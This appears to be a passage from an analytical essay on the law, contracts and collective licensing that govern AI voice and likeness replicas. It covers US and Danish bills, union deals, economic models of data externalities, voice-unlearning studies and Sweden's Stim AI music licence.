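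A comedian whose clip is removed can dispute the removal only by signing a statement in front of a notary, giving her address and agreeing that the person she mocked can sue her in federal court. That person can also get a subpoena from a court clerk to identify an anonymous uploader, without first persuading a judge that the clip is illegal. These rules would probably deter many people from disputing the removal of a legitimate joke.

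Supporters of the bill can point to its penalties for bad notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that a clip is illegal owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. Individuals who did not know that a replica was unauthorised can avoid liability by removing it promptly once they find out. The 2026 bill also adds the exclusions for libraries, archives and non-profit colleges. The Council for Innovation Promotion (C4IP), an advocacy group, argued in its *Fact Check* (2026) that an earlier version would protect innovation.

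These safeguards should deter companies that send notices in bulk. They help the comedian less, because the comedian would have to sue to collect the penalty. Much of the objection would be answered if platforms could leave up a clip they reasonably considered satire and be liable only for actual damages. This would not weaken the rule against ordinary unauthorised replicas.

Under the Danish exception, satire loses its protection if it becomes dangerous misinformation. Few people would defend the hundreds of fake posts about Greenland that Stampe mentioned, which misused the politician Karsten Hønge, but the same rule could make satirists worry that viewers will take a joke seriously.

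### Signing the right away

A right to refuse does little to protect people if every employer's standard contract requires them to give it up. The NO FAKES Act could make this worse, because once everyone has a federal right they can license, companies have a clear reason to ask for it. A new singer may have to grant her record company an exclusive ten-year licence to get a deal, and she might then need the company's permission to use a clone of her own voice. The Act does not stop the company from asking for another ten years when the licence ends.

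But companies already ask for such rights, often in vague terms and with no time limit. Under NO FAKES, the singer would have to sign in person, the licence would have to describe the uses, and she could renegotiate after ten years, perhaps with a much stronger reputation. AB 2602 gives companies another reason to be specific.

This improves on a perpetual licence but does little about the imbalance of power. Neither law sets a minimum price or forbids an employer from turning away a person who refuses permission. The Hollywood contract sets a price, but it does not forbid employers from turning such people away either. Statutes therefore define what counts as permission, while unions bargain over its price.

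### A face as property

Americans have treated fame as something they can trade since at least 1953, when a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between two chewing gum companies that a baseball player could sell the exclusive right to use his picture. Tennessee's law goes furthest of those discussed here because its right is freely assignable, so a singer could permanently sell the rights to her voice. NO FAKES also calls its right property, but it forbids a sale during the person's lifetime and lets heirs sell the right to anyone after the person dies.

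Many European legal systems start from personality rights, which protect a person's dignity and usually cannot be transferred. Denmark's decision to put its protection for likeness and voice in the Copyright Act therefore worries people who think the law should not treat a face like a song or a film, which an owner can sell. Someone who regrets selling the rights to their face cannot replace it the way a songwriter can write another song. A buyer could also use the face in profitable but humiliating ways, and people who need money would be under the most pressure to sell.

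One reply is that the Danish bill borrows a legal tool from copyright without treating a person as a work. It prohibits sharing an imitation without consent, and Stampe presents it as a right to one's own body and voice. Copyright law also gives courts familiar powers to order the removal of copies. Under data protection law, people can withdraw their consent, so a permanent sale is hard to guarantee unless the company has another legal ground for using the data.

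European law also allowed some trade in likenesses before generative AI. In 1999 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let Marlene Dietrich's heir claim damages for commercial uses of her name and image, and in 2006 it limited such claims to ten years after death. If the law recognized no commercial value in a likeness, performers could refuse its use but could not earn money by licensing it.

Permanent transfer is the more serious risk, but a legislature can forbid it while still allowing licences. NO FAKES does this for the living and limits how long a licence can last, which the ELVIS Act does not. NO FAKES is weaker after death. Holly Herndon wanted stewards who knew her work to look after her voice, but an heir could sell the federal right to an investment company with no interest in what the dead person would have accepted.

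### Training without a replica

None of these laws gives people control over training that produces no recognisable replica. Suppose a company trains a speech model on recordings of a thousand audiobook narrators and sells only synthetic voices that resemble none of them. NO FAKES does not regulate training as such, and it would not cover the product, which neither replicates a narrator nor is designed to copy identified people. The Danish prohibition would not apply either, because the company shares no imitation of anyone.

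AB 2602 covers contract clauses that let a replica of a person replace their work. A clause on training in a narrator's contract might not qualify, since a general model may well replace the narrators' work without being a replica of any of them. The ELVIS Act requires an identifiable voice, or a tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's voice or likeness without permission.

The laws can affect training indirectly when somebody fine-tunes a model on one person and distributes it as a way to copy that person, although liability comes from distributing the model, not from training it. For a general model, the narrators would have to rely on copyright in the recordings, performers' rights, data protection law or a contract, depending on where they live and what they have signed. A right over replicas would not help the speakers whose recordings went into Whisper's Māori training data,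 because Whisper turns speech into text and does not produce a voice.

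## How the arrangements compare

The laws on replicas give people no say over training, while the choirs and Te Hiku Media have a say only when a developer wants to use their own recordings. The table compares all nine arrangements on this and other points. It uses the British terms that Equity put to a ballot in November 2026 and Sora's settings from before OpenAI closed the app.

| Arrangement | People covered | Who decides | What one consent covers | How payment is set | Training | Binds outsiders? | How a person withdraws |
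|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollywood actors' contract | About 160,000 union members in 2023 | The actor for a replica; the union bargains over synthetics | Described uses in one project | Union minimum for the days of work replaced | Union gets notice of some licences | No | Refuses the next use; a strike suspends replicas |
| Games contract and union deals with AI companies | Performers who work under them; number unpublished | The performer | Usually one game or advertisement | Union minimums | Ethovox pays for it; Narrativ may not do it | No | Refuses the next use; Narrativ deletes the clone, but Ethovox keeps the contribution |
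| Equity–Pact offer | Almost 8,000 balloted | The performer | One project | Payment required; rate unpublished | No explicit protection | No | Refuses the next project; a strike suspends replicas |
| ElevenLabs' Voice Library | Over 10,400 paid contributors | The contributor sets limits; the company sets rates | Any permitted text from any customer | Company formula | Allowed unless the contributor opts out | No | Gives up to two years' notice; existing speech stays in use |
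| Sora's likeness settings | Users who registered; number unpublished | Each user | Any video by people the user chose | None | Not covered | No | Changed the setting and deleted videos |
| Holly+ | One singer, with hundreds of voters | Voters, subject to Herndon's veto | One official work | Fixed split of each sale | Herndon supplied her own recordings | No | Herndon keeps the rights to the model |
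| The choirs' data trust experiment | Hundreds of singers | A company under contract | Licences the company grants | Negotiated for commercial use | Covered | Only if they copy the recordings | Difficult for one singer; published models stay in use |
| Te Hiku's licence | Speakers in the archive and over 2,500 volunteers | Te Hiku, owned by five tribes | Any use Te Hiku approves | Benefits return to the community | Covered | No | Te Hiku decides about recordings already shared |
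| Legal rights in voice and face | Everyone within the law's reach | The person, then the heirs | Under NO FAKES, described uses for up to 10 years | Private bargaining, with damages for violations | Not covered | Yes | Lets the licence expire; demands removal of copies |

The laws can bind people who haven't signed an agreement because a court can compare a clip they made with the real voice, but that comparison doesn't show whether the voice was used to train a model.

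### Three meanings of scale

An arrangement can be large because it covers many people, because each decision under it takes little effort, or because it binds people who never agreed to it.

Legal rights cover the most people, followed by the Hollywood contract, ElevenLabs' library and the British offer. Te Hiku's volunteers come next, then the choirs, and Holly+ is last because it governs a single voice. The games contract and Sora are hard to place, in Sora's case because OpenAI does not appear to have published how many users registered a likeness. People covered by an arrangement do not necessarily take part in governing it. Only 37 singers voted in the choirs' poll, and the average proposal on the DAOstack platform drew votes from 8% of members.

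Nobody has published comparable accounts of what decisions cost, so any ranking is partly a judgement. Sora and ElevenLabs are the cheapest, because a person chooses the settings once and software applies them to every later request. The union contracts cost a great deal to negotiate, including a strike of almost four months in Hollywood, but a producer can now get each consent with a short description and a signature. Te Hiku's small team has to judge every request. Holly+ had approved 71 works by 2023, and if the whole $45,000 from its first sale went on administration, each approval cost about $630. The choirs' arrangement probably cost the most per person, since one dataset needed a paid steward, curators and two law firms. Enforcing a legal right against somebody who resists can cost more than any of these, although holding the right costs nothing.

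Legal rights also have the most power over people who never signed an agreement, although the two broadest bills, NO FAKES and the Danish bill, have not yet passed. The choirs' company has a little of this power because it holds performers' rights, which it can enforce against anyone who copies the recordings. The union contracts don't bind companies that haven't signed, but the signatories make most of the films and programmes that union members want to work on. ElevenLabs, Sora and Holly+ have the least power, since anyone who wants to avoid their rules can use another cloning program.

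The cheapest systems are among the weakest against outsiders, because enforcing a user's choice costs a company almost nothing only when it controls the software.

### One hundred interchangeable narrators

Even a narrator who is free to refuse may have no influence over the price. Suppose a publisher wants one voice clone for a series of manuals, values it at $5,000, and would be equally happy with any of 100 narrators. The narrator who most needs the money would accept as little as $100, the next $120, the next $140, and so on up to $2,080.

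The publisher can hire the first narrator for between $100 and $120, because the second would take the job at any higher price. If the first refuses on principle, the publisher pays the second at most $140, so the refusal costs the publisher about $20 and the publisher still gets the clone. Even if each narrator independently had a 95% chance of refusing, the chance that all 100 would refuse would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6%.

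A collective minimum raises the price. If a union contract sets the minimum at $1,000, the publisher has to pay that much, and 46 of the 100 narrators would accept it. The one who gets the job earns at least eight times as much as they would without the minimum. The other 99 still earn nothing from the job, and a single refusal still makes no difference.

Now suppose the publisher could use a synthetic voice that is worth $4,500 to it and costs $50, for a gain of $4,450. A human narrator is worth $5,000 to the publisher, so it will pay a narrator at most $5,000 − $4,450 = $550. With a minimum fee of $1,000, the publisher chooses the synthetic voice.

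| Situation | Publisher's choice | Narrator's pay |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | The lowest bidder | $100–$120 |
| The lowest bidder refuses | The next narrator | $120–$140 |
| Minimum of $1,000 | Any of 46 willing narrators | $1,000 |
| Minimum of $1,000, with a synthetic available | The synthetic | $0 |
| The same, with a $1,000 charge on synthetics | Any of 46 willing narrators | $1,000 |

The last row shows why SAG-AFTRA bargained over synthetics as well as replicas. Making synthetics more expensive raises what a producer will pay a person. However, the manuals could still come from a publisher that has not signed the contract.

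The example depends on the narrators being interchangeable. If the publisher wanted Michael Caine, a synthetic voice would be worth much less to it, and he could charge far more. Most working voice actors fall somewhere between these two cases. A regular client may value a particular narrator's timing or reliability, which gives the narrator some room to bargain alone.

### When one person's data replaces another's

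A developer trains a model on many recordings at once, so narrators are not competing for a single job. Each narrator still has little bargaining power, for a reason economists have studied in the market for personal data.

*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models an intermediary that buys information from consumers about what they would pay for a product, then sells it to the producer. Consumers resemble one another, so data about one helps to predict the others. Economists call this effect of one person's disclosure on people who had no part in it a data externality. The intermediary has to compensate each consumer only for the harm her own disclosure does to her, not for what it learns about her from other people's data. The gap between what the data is worth and what the intermediary pays grows with the number of consumers.

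This could apply to speech. Suppose a developer wants to estimate how people with a certain accent pronounce a vowel. The developer's uncertainty, measured as a variance, starts at 1. Each speaker's recording gives an estimate with an independent error, also of variance 1. After N speakers, the remaining variance is 1/(N + 1).

With 100 speakers, the remaining uncertainty is 1/101 of the original, so together they have removed about 99% of it. If one speaker had refused, 1/100 would have remained, so that speaker's recording contributed 1/100 − 1/101 = 1/10,100, or about 0.01%. A developer that paid all 100 speakers only for what each one added would pay for about 1% in total but receive 99%. In general, N speakers paid this way get 1/N of the value they create together. If they could withhold all the recordings at once, they could bargain over the whole amount.

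Real speech models do not improve according to this formula, and some speakers are much harder to replace. The first few recordings of a rare accent can improve a model a great deal, so Te Hiku's recordings of elders are worth more to a developer than the same number of hours from American audiobook narrators.

In Bergemann and colleagues' model, when consumers are alike, the intermediary does best to collect their data without their identities and sell it in aggregate. As the number of consumers grows, the intermediary can capture the full value of the information. A synthetic voice similarly draws on many speakers without identifying any of them.

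*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) found that low prices lead people to share more data than is good for them as a group, and that competition between the platforms buying it does not correct this and may make it worse. Under some conditions, people would be better off if the data market shut down. The paper proposes mediated data sharing as a remedy, which somewhat resembles the choirs' intermediary.

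*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that consent does not solve the problem either, because one person is harmed by data that another validly agreed to supply. In these economic models, the person who refuses loses privacy or pays a higher price, much as a narrator who refuses loses work to an AI model trained on colleagues who accepted. Some evidence does favour consent. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, models a firm that discloses customer records to a seller, which can change the prices that similar customers pay. In Sun's model, requiring consent worked better than minimising data or leaving the firm free to disclose it.

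### Removing a voice from a model

A company can easily delete a stored clone, but somebody can then upload a clip of the same person and make it again.

A performer might therefore ask the developer to retrain the general model without her recordings. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this would prevent cloning in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*. They trained a copy of VoiceBox, a text-to-speech model designed by Meta, on 50,000 hours of English speech. They then trained it again from scratch without ten of the speakers, who had about 20 minutes of audio each. Given a clip of one of the ten, the retrained model could still copy the voice almost as well as the original model. Its speech had an average similarity of 0.687 to the real person's, compared with 0.708 for the original.

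Retraining therefore honours a refusal to supply data but does not protect the voice. To protect the voice, Kim and colleagues used machine unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses a particular ability. They first had the original model read a text with no clip to imitate, so that it spoke in a random voice. They then trained a copy of the model to produce that random voice whenever it received a clip of one of the ten speakers. The similarity between the output and the speaker's voice fell to 0.169, about the level of two unrelated people. Listeners' average rating of how closely the output resembled the speaker fell from 4.44 to 1.28.

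Guided unlearning had little effect on other speakers. Their similarity score fell from 0.649 to 0.631, and the word error rate rose from 2.1% to 2.5%. Cruder methods did much more damage. One of them made the model respond to the ten speakers' clips with noise, and software transcribing that output got nearly half the words wrong. Guided unlearning also worked on a person who was not in the training data, which matters because most people who object to being cloned won't be in it either.

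*Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (Lee, Shin and Lee, 2026) later repeated the guided method on another model, F5-TTS, with less encouraging results. The training took 430 hours on two graphics chips, reduced similarity to the removed voices only from 0.657 to 0.510, and made the model noticeably worse at copying everybody else. A developer would also have to repeat the training as new removal requests came in.

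Lee and colleagues' method, TruS, needs no training. The operator keeps one recording of each person who has opted out. When a customer submits a clip of that person, TruS compares the model's internal activity with its average activity for 30 other speakers, and subtracts much of the difference while the model generates speech. TruS acts only on people who have opted out, so nobody else's voice changes. But the output's similarity to the opted-out person's voice fell only to 0.477, so much of the resemblance may remain. For people outside the training data, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.488, while the word error rate rose from 2.0% to 3.3%.

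In *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning*, Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues (2026) examined what happens as more people ask to have their voices blocked. They trained a third model, StyleTTS2, to respond to a blocked speaker's clip with another voice, and in one version penalised it for staying close to the blocked voices. The table gives the results for that version with those from the other two studies. The studies used different speaker-recognition software, so scores can be compared only within a study. On Lertpetchpun and colleagues' scale, even a randomly substituted voice scores about 0.63.

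| Method | Speakers removed | Similarity to removed speakers | Similarity to other speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without them, Kim and colleagues | 10 | 0.708 → 0.687 | 0.649 → 0.643 |
| Guided unlearning, Kim and colleagues | 10 | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| Guided unlearning repeated, Lee and colleagues | 10 | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| TruS, Lee and colleagues | 10 | 0.657 → 0.477 | Unchanged |
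| Unlearning with a penalty, Lertpetchpun and colleagues | 1 | 0.88 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.87 |
| The same | 15 | 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.87 → 0.85 |
| The same | 100 | 0.88 → 0.72 | 0.87 → 0.78 |

With one speaker removed, the model clearly treated that person differently, though its speech in response to their clips became harder to understand and less natural. With 100 removed, it copied them nearly as well as it copied everyone else, and everyone else's clones had got worse. With longer lists, a clip of one blocked person also often produced a voice very similar to another blocked person's. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested one model with one piece of recognition software and no human listeners, so better methods may do better. But 100 removals is a small number compared with the more than 5,000 Equity members who signed the letter asking for personality rights.

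A company that offers voice cloning online could instead check each clip against a list of people who have opted out. In the same study, a filter that always identified the speaker correctly worked well for all 100 people without reducing sound quality. A realistic filter failed, apparently because it wrongly matched almost everyone to someone on the list. Anyone who downloads a model can also remove a filter or switch off a system like TruS, whereas unlearning changes the model itself, though it cannot change copies downloaded earlier.

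Kim and colleagues warn that blocking one person's voice may also stop a model from copying others who sound similar. An actor who earns money from a licensed clone could lose work because someone with a similar voice opted out.

All these methods aim to remove a model's ability to imitate a particular person, but none removes what the model learned about speech in general from that person's recordings. *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026) makes this division explicit for speech recognisers, which do not imitate anyone. Its method disperses the clusters inside the model that identify individual speakers, while preserving the linguistic information needed for transcription. If OpenAI applied it to Whisper, the model might lose traces of individual Māori speakers and still transcribe Māori, which would do very little for people who objected to a company profiting from their language.

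### Collective licences for music

Withdrawal after training achieves so little that people need to bargain beforehand. Songwriters have long done this through music rights societies, which license many writers' songs together. A radio station pays one fee for the catalogue, and the society divides the money among its members.

Sweden's music rights society, Stim, had 113,181 members in 2025 and paid 78,134 of them, according to its *Annual report 2025*. It collected SEK 3,068 million and paid out SEK 2,658 million, an average of about SEK 34,000 for each member paid. Its running costs were 10.6% of revenue, or roughly SEK 2,900 per member. Stim therefore covers many people and makes each licensing decision fairly cheaply. None of the nine arrangements does both for AI training.

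In September 2025, Stim announced a licence for AI companies. Its first customer was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make covers and AI-generated songs (CISAC, *STIM launches world's first collective AI music licence*). A company that takes the licence may copy and analyse the licensed songs to train a model, and its customers may release the resulting music on streaming services. The company needs a new licence each time it retrains the model, and a separate agreement before anyone uses the music in a film or a large advertising campaign. Stim's *License for AI services* also requires the company to label its output as AI-generated and to keep that output from reducing the royalty pool for conventional music.

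The licence requires payment for both training and output. Stim divides the training money equally among all the works in the licence. If a company paid SEK 1 million to train on 10,000 songs, each song would earn SEK 100, and a writer with five songs would get SEK 500. Equal division avoids the problem in the vowel example because each writer gets an average share of what the group can negotiate. With 100 equal contributors, an average share of the full value is 100 times what any one of them adds alone. Stim could negotiate the full value only if the developer had no alternative to the licence.

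For output, Stim wants to pay the writers whose songs influenced each generated track. The AI company must hire an approved firm, such as the start-up Sureel, to estimate that influence and report every month. Stim calls the method "relatively new and untested". If it proves unreliable, Stim will divide the output money according to how the company used the works in training.

Stim's members keep an individual veto over licensing. The first version of the licence covered only works whose owners Stim had asked individually. In May 2026 members voted to make Stim responsible for their AI rights from 1 June unless they opt out, but no song enters a licence until its writer approves that song, according to Stim (2026). If a member does nothing, Stim monitors her rights but licenses none of her songs. This combines opt-in licensing with automatic enrolment in enforcement, which would suit performers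 who distrust AI but could not afford to sue.

It is too early to call the licence a success. Neither the annual report nor an interview with Stim's leaders, *When the value of music is challenged, we must drive development* (2026), gives the number of licensees, the number of approved songs or the income from AI. Song-by-song approval may also leave the catalogue too small to interest a large developer.

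Other societies are following. GEMA, the German society, offers a licensed dataset for training, and Hypebot's *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026) reports that the Canadian society SOCAN has begun developing tools for opt-in consent and attribution. On 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled that the music generator Suno, which had trained without a licence, had infringed copyright by memorising and reproducing six songs from GEMA's catalogue. *Tysk dom mot AI-musik kan få globala konsekvenser* (Colliander, 2026) reports that Suno must disclose its income from the songs and pay damages. The threat of a similar judgment gives other developers a reason to buy a licence, though it may be weaker for a model that does not reproduce any song closely enough to prove memorisation.

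### Why voices are harder to pool than songs

A society for voices would first need a right to license. Songwriters have copyright in their songs, which they can enforce even against people with whom they have no contract. When voices are used to train AI, the nearest equivalent is performers' rights, which performers often sign over to whoever pays for the recording. Stim represents the composition and generally not the recording, according to its advice to members, *What should I do if I want my music to be included*. It could include recordings in the first AI licence only because it chose writers and publishers who also owned the recordings.

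When a company owns the recordings, performers may receive none of the licence fee. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians sued Universal Music and Warner Music over money from AI companies. The union says the labels licensed recordings to Suno and Udio for training and kept the proceeds, although its collective agreement entitles session musicians to payment for new uses. Universal said it wanted to settle through negotiation, and Warner said it was disappointed by the lawsuit, according to Nyheter24's *Musikjättar stäms över AI-pengar* (2026). The musicians' union could sue under a payment clause, whereas the film contract gives actors notice of some training licences but no share of the fee.

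Songs are also harder to replace than recorded speech. A radio station needs the particular songs its listeners want, so it gains from a licence that covers nearly everything. A developer of a general speech model needs enough speech of the right kinds, and can get it from other speakers or generate it with another model. Nine-tenths of the training data for Alania-2, the Turkish system, was synthetic. A society of voice actors would have to represent most of the available speakers of a language or accent before its refusal to license did developers much harm.

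Dividing the money for output would be difficult too. A generated song may contain a melody or chord sequence that resembles an existing work, and songs have standard identification numbers that help a society find the writer. A synthetic voice, by contrast, reflects millions of hours of speech by people the developer may not be able to name. The society could divide the money by hours of recording, as Ethovox agreed to do, but it would first need a reliable list of who was in the data.

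Finally, a blanket licence suits replicas badly. A voice clone can make an actor seem to say anything, whereas playing a song on the radio does not suggest that the songwriter endorses the programme around it. Many performers would want to approve each project, which would remove most of the savings from pooling. A society would therefore work best if it licensed training for models that imitate none of its members, and left replicas to individual consent under a union contract. Ethovox's agreement with SAG-AFTRA largely worked this way. But a developer who thought 3.6% of revenue was too much could train on other recordings, and the union had no equivalent of GEMA's copyright claim to stop it.
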